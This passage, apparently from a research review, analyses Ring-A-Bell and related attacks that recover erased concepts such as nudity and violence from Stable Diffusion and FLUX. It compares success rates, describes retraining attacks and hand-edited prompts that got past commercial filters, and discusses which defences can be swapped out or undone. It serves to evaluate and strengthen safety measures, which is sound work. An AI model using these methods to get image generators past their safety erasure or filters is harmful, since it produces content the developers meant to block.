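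This should do little harm to the concept vector, because subtracting matched prompts removes the template, but it matters for the search. Ring-A-Bell looks for text near the soft prompt, and much of the distance between two texts reflects sentence structure and other words. A candidate can get closer to the target by matching features that barely affect the picture. In MMP-Attack, success was highest with a weight of about 0.1 on the text target and 1 on the picture target, and it fell quickly at higher text weights. Adding a picture target to Ring-A-Bell's search might find better prompts for the same concept, but nobody seems to have tried it.

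### Which encoders newer generators use

Open generators have moved away from the single CLIP encoder in stages:

| Generator | Text encoders | What reaches the denoiser from CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | The full table of token rows |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | A different CLIP | Nothing |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and a larger CLIP | 768 of the 2,048 numbers in each row |
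| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | The same two CLIPs and T5 | Part of the CLIP rows, which sit alongside the T5 rows |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5 | One summary vector |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | A Mistral vision-language model | Nothing |
| Qwen-Image | A Qwen vision-language model | Nothing |

A perfect Ring-A-Bell match would control a little over a third of the numbers in each row of SDXL's text input. It would control none of the rows in FLUX.1, because those come from T5. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUX.1's text input as a sequence of T5 tokens plus a pooled CLIP vector, which leaves out the 77-row table that Ring-A-Bell tries to match. However, a prompt that matches the table well will usually also have a pooled vector similar to the target's.

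### Does the vector make sense in T5?

An attacker could instead compute the concept vector with T5, but *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, which introduced the ReFlux attack on erased FLUX models, argues that this would work poorly. Its researchers took the 50 nudity prompt pairs that Hsu and colleagues released, computed the average difference with CLIP and again with T5, and listed the vocabulary words closest to each vector. The five words closest to the CLIP vector were all about nudity, while those closest to the T5 vector included "matter", "leader" and "discipline". They conclude that Ring-A-Bell's mechanism can't transfer directly because T5 represents the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words.

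The test shows that the T5 vector doesn't resemble any single word for the concept. It is weaker evidence that the attack would fail, because Ring-A-Bell adds the vector to a prompt's embedding and compares whole candidate prompts with the sum, rather than searching for the word nearest to the vector. A vector could be far from every single word and still move a sentence's embedding in the right direction. Passing the sum directly to an unerased FLUX model, with a harmless concept such as cars, would test this without a search for matching prompts.

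The other reason is computing time. A T5 embedding in FLUX can have 256 rows of 4,096 numbers, almost 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's table. According to *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, optimising one prompt with gradients can take more than 20 minutes on FLUX. That wouldn't stop a patient attacker. In Ma and colleagues' timings, Ring-A-Bell took about an hour per prompt on Stable Diffusion.

### Ring-A-Bell's prompts on erased FLUX models

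*Erased, But Not Forgotten* reports that prompt attacks designed for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on FLUX. Tae and colleagues tested directly whether Ring-A-Bell prompts carry over from Stable Diffusion to FLUX. They searched for prompts using only the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran the same prompts on six erased versions each of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. The erasure methods included ESD, Concept Ablation and EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX.

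For nudity they used 95 I2P prompts with three images each and scored the images in two ways. The strict score counts five kinds of explicit exposure. The permissive score also counts bare male chests, bellies, armpits and feet. For violence they used 256 prompts with three images each, and for each painter 50 prompts with one image each. A painter counts as recovered if a classifier that covers 129 classes ranks him among its top three guesses. I averaged their published rates over the erased models (six for nudity and violence, three for each painter):

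| Concept | Generator | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, strict | FLUX.1-dev | 7.6% | 20.4% | +12.8 |
| Nudity, strict | SD 1.4 | 8.6% | 13.0% | +4.4 |
| Nudity, permissive | FLUX.1-dev | 23.7% | 30.0% | +6.3 |
| Nudity, permissive | SD 1.4 | 18.8% | 43.0% | +24.2 |
| Violence | FLUX.1-dev | 21.3% | 23.9% | +2.5 |
| Violence | SD 1.4 | 39.0% | 41.4% | +2.4 |
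| Van Gogh | FLUX.1-dev | 5.3% | 15.3% | +10.0 |
| Van Gogh | SD 1.4 | 9.3% | 14.7% | +5.3 |
| Picasso | FLUX.1-dev | 11.3% | 56.7% | +45.3 |
| Picasso | SD 1.4 | 16.0% | 72.7% | +56.7 |

By the strict score, the prompts gained more on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion, whose encoder produced them, but by the permissive score they gained much less. Tae and colleagues say that transfer to FLUX is lower because of the limits of a black-box attack, but it isn't lower by the strict score, which they treat as the main one.

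The two scores differ because many of the attack's images on Stable Diffusion show partly undressed people. On the model erased with a method called EAP, Ring-A-Bell scored 32.63% on the permissive score and 1.75% on the strict one. The strict score is closer to what the developers tried to erase, and by that measure the attack did little or nothing against four of the six erased Stable Diffusion models. On ESD it scored 11.23%, compared with the 35.79% that Hsu and colleagues reported with the same number of prompts. The two teams trained their own erased models, ran their own searches and set up the detector differently, so the reason for the gap isn't clear.

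Ring-A-Bell's prompts raised the strict rate on all six FLUX models, but some of the rise is probably because they elicit nudity more strongly than the ordinary prompts do, even without erasure. Concept Ablation barely worked on FLUX, leaving the strict rate at 18.60%, against 19.65% for the unerased model, so it can serve as a rough stand-in for an unerased FLUX. Ring-A-Bell's prompts doubled its rate to 39.30%, so they elicit nudity more strongly even on a generator whose token rows come from T5.

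Dividing by this stand-in gives a rough idea of how much gets past the other erasures. On EraseAnything, the ratio is 0.55 for ordinary prompts and 0.47 for Ring-A-Bell, so there is no sign that the attack gets around it. The ratio rises slightly on ESD, from 0.19 to 0.25, and much more on EAP, from 0.09 to 0.28, and on another method, MACE, from 0.11 to 0.38. However, Tae and colleagues had to adapt EAP and MACE to FLUX themselves, and they adapted only one stage of MACE, so these larger increases may be due more to the adaptations than to the attack.

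The violence rate hardly changed on average. Against FLUX, the attack clearly raised it on three of the six models and lowered it on two, including EAP, where it fell from 22.27% to 7.68%.

The Picasso results are the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Yin and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell's prompts brought back Picasso's style on ESD only 8% of the time, whereas Tae and colleagues report 70% on their version of the same erasure. The scoring may explain much of this. Tae and colleagues count a style as recovered if it ranks in the classifier's top three guesses, a loose test they chose because the unerased FLUX model never gets Picasso or Van Gogh as the top guess. Strings of unrelated tokens may also make a generator produce fragmented, abstract pictures, which a classifier could easily rank as close to Picasso. Prompts made with the concept vector set to zero would show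 how often this happens. Scores for Van Gogh, whose style is harder to produce by accident, rose by only 5 to 10 points.

Ring-A-Bell's average strict score on FLUX was higher than those of P4D (12.9%) and UnlearnDiff (15.9%), which use the erased model's weights. That comparison is doubtful because both of those attacks needed rewriting for T5. Some of their runs may also have used far fewer than 285 images per rate. Under the permissive score, half of the 24 rates for these two attacks are exact multiples of one fifteenth, such as 6.67% and 46.67%, but with 285 images only about one rate in 19 should be.

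Even so, something carried over from CLIP to FLUX. FLUX's CLIP summary vector may carry the concept, or its T5 encoder may pick it up from real words in the prompts. The two encoders run separately, so an experimenter could give the attack prompt to one and the original prompt to the other, then swap them. Until someone does this, a Ring-A-Bell result on FLUX can't show whether the shared encoder matters. This also matters to defenders, because researchers already use the prompts to test erasure. *FlowErase-RL*, for example, uses three existing prompt sets on flow-matching models, the family that includes FLUX.

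For SDXL, Ma and colleagues show example images from erased versions but give no success rates.

### What retraining recovers from FLUX

Tae and colleagues used Ring-A-Bell as a baseline for their own attack, Concept Score Relearning (CSR), which changes the erased model's weights. CSR is a white-box attack because it needs those weights and the original model. It shows how much of a concept someone with full access can recover from FLUX.

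FLUX predicts a velocity, which is the direction from the clean picture to pure noise, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts the noise itself. CSR works with either. Write $f_{\theta^*}$ for the original model's prediction, whichever kind it is. CSR trains the erased model to output

$$f_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\eta_R\,\big[f_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-f_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

when the prompt is the erased concept $c$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, and $\eta_R$ is the restoration strength. This is the training target of ESD with the minus sign changed to a plus. The original model first draws 40 pictures of the concept, and CSR adds noise to them to get the latents $z_t$ for training. On one graphics card the procedure takes about five minutes for FLUX and 2.4 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

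CSR raised the average strict nudity rate from 7.60% to 50.47% on the erased FLUX models and from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion. It also worked on harmless objects such as cars, cats and airplanes. On FLUX models erased with ESD, a CLIP-based test recognised these objects in 10% of images before the attack and 51% after it. On Stable Diffusion, the figures were 1% and 56%.

The nudity result on FLUX can't be explained by recovery alone, because the unerased model scored only 19.65% on the same prompts. CSR's default restoration strength is 3, which trains the model to exaggerate the concept. At strength 1, where the target is exactly the original model's prediction, a single run against ESD raised the rate from 3.51% to 10.88%, about half the original model's rate. At strength 3, the same test reached 38.25%, about twice the original rate. The run at strength 1 is a better guide to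 how much of the original behaviour comes back, although a longer run might recover more.

CSR also depends on the pictures it trains on. When Tae and colleagues replaced the 40 pictures of the concept with landscapes and kept the rest of the procedure the same, the rate on FLUX fell from 38.25% to 2.81%, no higher than the erased model's own rate.

### Commercial services

Hsu and colleagues tested four hosted services around September 2023: Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of SDXL. They took prompts that Ring-A-Bell had produced for the erased models and counted how many tokens, on average, they had to change by hand before a service generated the concept:

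| Service | Changes for nudity | Changes for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Hosted SDXL | 1.33 | 0 |

These are average edit counts, so they don't show how many prompts failed altogether or how many attempts each success took. The averages are all whole numbers, halves, quarters or thirds, which suggests that each is based on only a handful of prompts.

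For nudity, three of the services blocked nearly all of the original prompts. The number of changes made on those services was also at least twice the 16 tokens in a typical Ring-A-Bell nudity prompt. With that many changes, the successes are due mostly to the person's edits, so they provide little evidence about the concept vector. The experiment lacked a control in which the same changes were made to an ordinary prompt to see whether it got through just as often.

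Hosted SDXL needed almost no changes. This may be because one of its encoders is CLIP ViT-L/14, but the service may equally have had weak filters. For violence, DALL·E 2 needed far more changes than the others. Hsu and colleagues attribute its resistance to its checks and its filtered training data. No prompt can recover a concept that a model never learned, but removing adult content wouldn't by itself explain the resistance to violent prompts.

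Ma and colleagues tried JPA on DALL·E 2, Midjourney, hosted SDXL and PixArt-α, an open model whose text encoder is T5. They report that JPA needed no manual changes, but they support this with example images and give no success rates. The examples show that the attack can work, but not how often it does or whether an ordinary prompt would have worked just as well.

All of these results describe services as they were when the researchers tested them, and a company can change its model or filters at any time without announcing it. OpenAI has since released DALL·E 3. Yang and colleagues tried MMP-Attack on DALL·E 3 and on another service, Imagine Art. Their task suits this kind of test because a service has no reason to block a picture of a car. If a suffix found with CLIP turns a bird into a car there, the attack has transferred to an unknown encoder. When an attack aimed at nudity or violence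 fails, the cause could be the encoder, the training data or the filters, and someone outside the company can't tell which.

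## Which defences lower the success rate, and what does a low rate show?

Several defences reduce Ring-A-Bell's success rate to a few percent. Some change the prompt's embedding before it reaches the denoiser, some retrain the encoder that produces it, and some screen the prompt text. How much a low rate shows depends on where in the pipeline the defence acts and how its developers obtained the attack prompts.

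### Subtracting the concept before generation

Ring-A-Bell adds a concept vector to a prompt's embedding. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, subtract one:

$$e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta e,\qquad \Delta e=f(\text{concept's name})-f(\text{empty prompt})$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder, $e$ is the embedding of the user's prompt, and $\hat\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The vector $\Delta e$ serves the same purpose as Ring-A-Bell's $\hat c$, but it is computed from the concept's name alone, without averaging over scenes. To erase several concepts at once, the program encodes their names as one comma-separated text, because adding separate vectors for "gull" and "sparrow" would subtract what all birds have in common twice.

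The program subtracts only when the prompt seems to contain the concept. It measures the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between $e$ and $\Delta e$ and turns it into a score:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta)/\gamma}}$$

The threshold $\beta$ differs from concept to concept, and $\gamma=0.02$ makes the curve steep. When $\alpha<\beta$, $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5 and the program leaves the prompt unchanged. The program removes half the vector from a prompt just above the threshold and 92% from one that is 0.05 above it. To check that a threshold can work, Xiong and colleagues generated prompts with and without concepts such as "chair", "red" and "Van Gogh". The two groups' similarities overlapped little, and prompts that used a synonym scored about as high as prompts that named the concept.

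This works against Ring-A-Bell because a prompt that expresses the concept strongly also triggers the subtraction more reliably. But the program never subtracts more than one full vector. In the toy case, the soft prompt for a beach with a car at strength 2 was (0.5, 1.9, 0.3). Taking away the car vector (0, 0.9, −0.05) once leaves (0.5, 1.0, 0.35), which has as much car as "farm with a car". An attack that overshoots far enough should therefore survive. Xiong and colleagues found that very few of Ring-A-Bell's prompts did:

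| Defence | Ring-A-Bell's success on 380 prompts |
|---|---|
| SLD | 78.68% |
| SAFREE | 55.80% |
| Receler | 4.21% |
| MACE | 3.95% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1.05% |

Semantic Surgery let 4 prompts through, compared with 15 for MACE, an erasure method that edits the denoiser. One explanation is that the search rarely finds real text as extreme as the soft prompt, so the hard prompts don't overshoot by much. Another is that the defence's vector may be longer than the attack's.

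It isn't clear what the 380 prompts are meant to produce. Xiong and colleagues say the prompts target object erasure, but 380 is four times 95, the size of Hsu and colleagues' nudity set, and the threshold listed for what appears to be this test is the one used for nudity. If the set contains four versions of each of 95 prompts, the results are less independent than the paper's significance test assumes. Xiong and colleagues say they expanded the test set but don't mention any search that took the subtraction into account.

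The paper also reports a 0.0% success rate for the white-box attack UnlearnDiff, with images that were often badly degraded. It attributes the attack's failure to the gate, since an attacker needs an embedding that produces the concept but falls on the "absent" side of the threshold. The gate may instead give the search too little information to find such an embedding. Gradient attacks need the success measure to change a little when the prompt changes a little. At 0.1 above the threshold, the slope of the gate's curve is about a fortieth of its maximum, and it shrinks more than tenfold with each further 0.05. The paper doesn't describe how the adapted attack dealt with this, so the attack may have failed because its search got stuck.

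The defence has little effect on ordinary images or generation time. Generating a picture took 3.21 seconds instead of 3.11. After the team erased 100 painters' styles, the model's scores on 30,000 everyday captions were identical to the original's: a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 14.04 and a CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, of 31.34. One would expect this if the gate almost never opened for such captions. When the team erased nudity, the CLIP score fell to 30.75, so the defence did alter some ordinary pictures.

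A picture can still contain a concept that was removed from the text. When Xiong and colleagues erased "tree" and asked for "a road", the model still drew trees, because roads in its training pictures often have them. They therefore offer an optional second pass, in which a detector checks the picture and, if it finds the concept, the program generates again with the concept subtracted. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the unprotected model produced 751 detections of exposed body parts. Subtraction alone reduced this to 47, and adding the second pass reduced it to 1. The detector also makes mistakes. It sometimes mistook trucks for cars, and erasing cars with its help lowered the recognition rate for the other nine objects from 87.56% to 79.78%. The Ring-A-Bell test did not use the second pass.

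### Projecting the concept out of risky tokens

SAFREE also edits the embedding while the model runs, but it uses a projection. To project a vector $e$ away from a direction $u$ of length 1, one removes whatever part of $e$ lies along it:

$$e'=e-(e\cdot u)\,u$$

Unlike a subtraction of fixed size, projection removes more when the embedding has a larger component along $u$. In the toy case, with $u$ along the car vector, the strength-2 soft prompt becomes about (0.5, 0.02, 0.40), and the plain beach prompt projects to almost exactly the same point. Raising the strength does not help the attacker if the projection covers the whole embedding and uses the right direction.

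SAFREE applies the projection only to selected tokens. Xiong and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, because the encoder's attention layers spread a concept over the whole sequence and the denoiser can rebuild it from the unchanged rows. The concept vector fits their argument because it also changes the padding rows. SAFREE's 55.80% is consistent with this, but confirming it would require a test that applies the projection to every row. On the I2P prompts, SAFREE left 82 detections compared with SLD's 149, and it took 3.96 seconds per image. Xiong and colleagues give no FID or CLIP score for SAFREE, so their comparison doesn't show how it affects ordinary pictures.

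### Retraining the text encoder

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE both erase a concept by training the encoder. Each alternates between searching for input embeddings that still make the current model draw the concept and training the encoder to map those embeddings to something else. This aims to cover more of the embedding space than the concept's name does.

The search for adversarial embeddings takes the most computation. Yin and colleagues report that AdvUnlearn draws a fresh noisy picture at every step of the search, uses 800 adversarial embeddings in total, and takes 1,170 minutes. S-GRACE uses a single noisy picture per search and compensates with a term that keeps the embedding's meaning close to the target concept's. It needs 32 adversarial embeddings and four minutes. Without that term, UnlearnDiff's success rate against S-GRACE rose from 12.68% to 73.94%.

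In the second stage, S-GRACE minimises

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big\{\big[1+\mathrm{sim}\big(f(c),f_\theta(a_i)\big)\big]+w_1\big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(a_i),f_\theta(a_i)\big)\big]\Big\}+\frac{w_2}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\lVert f(b_j)-f_\theta(b_j)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ is the one in training, $c$ is the concept, $a_i$ are the adversarial embeddings, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The first bracket pushes the new encoder's output for each adversarial embedding away from the concept. The second keeps that output near what the old encoder gave for the same input, so that a request for a church, say, turns into something related and not into noise. In the last term, the $b_j$ are words that often accompany the concept, suggested by GPT-4, and the new encoder has to leave them as they were.

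Yin and colleagues compared the results for nudity on 142 prompts:

| Defence | Edits | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 7.75% | 16.90% | 19.72% | 21.13% | 29.30 | 15.04 |
| S-GRACE | Encoder | 2.11% | 5.63% | 14.79% | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 3.52% | 7.75% | 29.58% | 30.99% | 30.23 | 15.70 |
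| Receler | Denoiser | 26.76% | 1.10% | 31.20% | 42.25% | 31.02 | 14.10 |
| CPE | Denoiser | 3.52% | 0.00% | 37.32% | 30.28% | 31.19 | 13.89 |

The two encoder edits resist the white-box attacks best, but their images also match everyday captions less well than those from the other defences. How much the match worsens depends on which concept is erased. With Van Gogh's style erased, S-GRACE scores 31.22 on caption match, almost as high as the original model.

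Ring-A-Bell's success rate against a defence is a poor predictor of the rates in the other columns. CPE has the lowest Ring-A-Bell rate in the table, yet P4D succeeded against it more than a third of the time. Receler's 1.10% can't be compared with its 26.76% for plain prompts, because the two figures probably come from different sets of prompts.

Another attack uses textual inversion to learn a new input embedding for the concept from pictures. It succeeded 59.86% of the time on S-GRACE and 57.75% on AdvUnlearn, but only 5.63% on STEREO, which was trained against that kind of embedding. The retrained encoders can therefore still produce embeddings that carry the concept, though ordinary text does not easily produce them.

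### Screening the prompt

A prompt classifier blocks prompts for forbidden content before they reach the image model. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier pairs the user's prompt with a statement about its topic and estimates how likely the statement is to follow from the prompt. It was fine-tuned on about 250,000 texts, 40% of them unsafe, including image captions, Wikipedia comments and scene descriptions from IMDb's parental guide. One version flags only prompts that score above 0.95, and the other flags those scoring 0.8 or more, which catches more unsafe prompts but raises more false alarms.

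El Khader and colleagues say that DiffGuard has 14% higher recall and 8% higher precision than four rival filters. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the prompts it flags that are unsafe. The researchers tested DiffGuard on their own prompts and on prompts from SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, but not on prompts from Ring-A-Bell.

There are two reasons to expect that a text filter would do well against Ring-A-Bell. Its search often picks words that name the concept or sit close to it, and a classifier can react to those words in the middle of nonsense. The nonsense itself is also a giveaway. A language model can score how predictable a string $s$ of $K$ tokens is by its perplexity:

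$$\mathrm{PPL}(s)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log q(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big)$$

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If every token in a sentence about a beach has a probability of 1 in 50, the sentence's perplexity is 50. Tokens chosen by a genetic search get far lower probabilities, so the perplexity is much higher and a simple cut-off would catch the string.

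DiffGuard is a classifier that doesn't measure perplexity and was trained mostly on readable text, so its output is hard to predict for a string of fragments with no obviously unsafe word. A perplexity filter could catch such strings, but many people write image prompts as lists of keywords, artists' names and camera settings, and a cut-off strict enough to stop every attack string would probably block some of their prompts too.

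An attacker can overcome both obstacles, since a search such as AutoDAN's can produce readable prompts. Text filters also miss innocent-looking prompts that produce inappropriate pictures, such as many of those in I2P.

### Old prompts on new encoders

A Ring-A-Bell score means little unless the reader knows how the tester got the prompts. The search takes about an hour per prompt, so testers have a strong incentive to reuse finished ones. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report Ring-A-Bell rates for eight erased models, and each rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 95, the size of Hsu and colleagues' nudity set. Their figures for the white-box attacks fit 142 prompts instead. The simplest explanation is that they ran the published Ring-A-Bell prompts and did no new search. *FlowErase-RL* also relies on existing attack prompts.

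Yin and colleagues probably searched for their own prompts, because their rates for the defences they measured are consistent with a set of 142 prompts and they list the search settings. They used a strength of 3 with 16 tokens for nudity, 0.9 with 38 tokens for styles, and 5.5 with 75 tokens for objects. They don't say which encoder the search used for S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn.

Here are the nudity rates that more than one of these papers gives for the same defence:

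| Defence | Yin and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.06% | 50.53% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.90% | 2.11% | – |
| RECE | 13.38% | 10.53% | – |
| STEREO | 7.75% | 8.42% | – |
| MACE | – | 6.32% | 3.95% |
| Receler | 1.10% | – | 4.21% |

The last column assumes that the 380 prompts are about nudity, and the RECE and Receler figures in the first column come from other publications. The papers' figures agree for STEREO but differ by a factor of eight for AdvUnlearn, the only defence in the table that changes the encoder.

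Reusing old Ring-A-Bell prompts is a reasonable test of the attack against defences that change the denoiser, such as ESD, STEREO and MACE, but not against defences that change the text encoder. The search doesn't use the denoiser, so running it again would give the same kind of prompts, apart from random variation. It does use the encoder: it chose the prompt $\hat P$ by its embedding under the original encoder, $f(\hat P)$, whereas the erased model feeds its denoiser $f_\theta(\hat P)$. For example, the original encoder may place a string of fragments close to "beach with a car". Training has changed the encoder's output for car-like inputs, so the new encoder may map the same string to "beach with a boat" or to an embedding with no clear meaning. The prompt then fails, but this doesn't show whether another string would produce a car through the new encoder. The denoiser hasn't changed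 and will still draw a car from any embedding that represents one.

A fair test would score candidate prompts with the retrained encoder but keep the original encoder's embedding as the target, because the denoiser was trained on embeddings from the original. A fair test of Semantic Surgery would have to include the subtraction in the search. The white-box results give some indication of how much this could matter. P4D and UnlearnDiff, which use the changed model, got through S-GRACE more than twice as often as Ring-A-Bell on nudity. On violence, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against S-GRACE 6.93% of the time and P4D 38.61%.

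The 16.90% on AdvUnlearn might come from a fair test of this sort. If Yin and colleagues searched with AdvUnlearn's encoder while Xiang and colleagues reused old prompts, we would expect a gap in this direction. The detectors and the copies of the erased model may also differ, and the papers don't include enough information to tell what caused the gap.

The old prompts are the right test in one case, when a company keeps its retrained encoder private. An attacker who has only the public CLIP can then do no better than search for prompts with it.

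### Low because the model is broken, or because the sample is small

Yin and colleagues' work on S-GRACE shows that a model can reach a zero attack success rate by losing its ability to generate coherent images. When they removed the term that keeps adversarial inputs near their old meaning, UnlearnDiff's success rate fell to 0.00%, and removing the protection for accompanying words had the same effect. But the CLIP score halved to about 16, the FID rose from 15 to around 90, and the model could no longer draw coherent pictures of anything. They aptly call this trivially robust. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with a quality score.

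Even if an attack never succeeds on a small test set, its true success rate may be above zero. If none of 95 prompts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. For the objects and styles, which have 50 prompts each, the limit is about 6%.

A 1% success rate does not make a service with many users safe. If each new prompt had an independent 1.05% chance of working, the rate measured against Semantic Surgery, an attacker would need about 66 prompts for an even chance of at least one success. Generating them would take about three days of computing at the speed Ma and colleagues measured for Ring-A-Bell. This estimate is crude, because the four prompts that succeeded may share something the rest lack, but a persistent attacker needs only one prompt that works.

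### What remains when the text no longer works

Xiang and colleagues asked whether an erased model can still draw a concept when nobody describes it. They gave each model an empty prompt and tested whether it could redraw pictures of the concept that the original Stable Diffusion had made. On the five models where Ring-A-Bell did worst, the answer was mostly yes:

| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | Learned embedding | Empty prompt |
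|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 6.32% | 81.69% | 50.00% | 92.96% |
| RECE | 10.53% | 63.38% | 66.90% | 80.28% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.11% | 23.24% | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 13.38% | 2.82% | 71.13% |
| STEREO | 8.42% | 25.35% | 16.90% | 80.99% |

The gap is clearest with SalUn, an erasure method from research on making models forget training data. SalUn blocked every Ring-A-Bell prompt and nearly every learned embedding, but the erased model still redrew 71% of the pictures. The test also worked on harmless concepts, with rates of 68% to 78% for the tench on five erased models and 44% to 80% for Van Gogh's style on eight.

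Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods cut the link from text to image and leave the visual knowledge in place. This is clearly true of the preferred version of AdvUnlearn, because it does not change the denoiser, where that knowledge is stored.

For the models with an edited denoiser, the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The test starts from a picture of the concept, and any method that recovers the starting noise for a picture may put much of the picture's content into that noise. The denoiser could then reproduce the picture using only its general ability to generate images. The main experiments don't include a control that runs the same test on pictures of something absent from the model's training data. If the model reproduced those pictures just as well, the high rates would be weak evidence that it retains the concept.

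On the tench, five methods that erase in different ways all score within ten points of each other. This gives some reason to doubt that the test measures how much of the concept each method destroyed, since such a test would probably produce a wider spread. The scores could also be close because none of the five destroyed much. The AdvUnlearn result fits both explanations. Its score of 78.87% is roughly what the test gives on an intact denoiser, and ESD, RECE and STEREO all score slightly higher.

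Xiang and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from the recovered starting noises for four objects. The noises showed no visible grouping by object, but the denoiser's internal activity fell into four clear groups. The researchers take this as proof that the noise awakens knowledge of the object. The same result would also occur if the noise contained a picture in a form that the grouping method couldn't detect, because the denoiser would then be processing four kinds of picture.

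Still, there is other evidence that erased denoisers keep their concepts. Learned embeddings recovered nudity from MACE half the time. The short retraining runs that Liu and Zhang reported, and concept score relearning on FLUX, brought harmless objects back within minutes. These tests also have incomplete controls, but their weaknesses differ, so they are less likely to all be wrong in the same direction. The case of the road and its trees is further evidence, since no text mentioned the trees.

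A low Ring-A-Bell score means that the concept is hard to reach with prompts found through the public encoder. This is useful for judging a service that takes only text, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to draw the concept.

### Protection in a separate encoder

Xiang and colleagues' test needs the model's weights, and so does retraining, so the last comparison is between a model on a company's server and one anybody can download.

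A retrained encoder is a separate file that can be moved between models. Yin and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one when the model runs on a server. They trained S-GRACE's encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used it in three related models without further training. UnlearnDiff's success rate fell from 95.74% to 22.70% on version 1.5, from 83.10% to 23.24% on Protogen, and from 90.14% to 43.97% on DreamShaper. A company that runs many variants of the same generator could protect them all with one encoder. Yin and colleagues also retrained the first of SDXL's two encoders, and the rate of nudity on the I2P prompts dropped from 11.33% to 5.42%.

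S-GRACE is easy to undo because it changes only the text encoder and leaves the denoiser as it was. The original CLIP encoder is a free download, so anyone with a copy of the protected model can put it back and recover Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no search, training or loss of quality. For a public release, an erasure in the encoder alone offers about as much protection as the safety checker, which users can switch off. Semantic Surgery, SAFREE and DiffGuard are just as easy to remove, because all three are extra code around an unchanged model.

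Edits to the denoiser are harder to undo because there is no single part to replace. But the unedited Stable Diffusion is also public, so anyone who wants the erased concept can use that instead. Erasing concepts from released weights makes more sense for a new model whose developers publish only the erased version. In that case the erasure has to withstand retraining, which none of the Ring-A-Bell scores measures.

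The defences rank differently when the model runs on a company's server, because users can't swap the encoder or skip the subtraction, and the company sees every prompt. Xiong and colleagues point out that their gate can also flag attacks, since attack prompts tend to score high for the erased concept even when the picture is harmless. A company could log those scores and investigate accounts that repeatedly get high ones, which would also reduce the number of tries an attacker gets.
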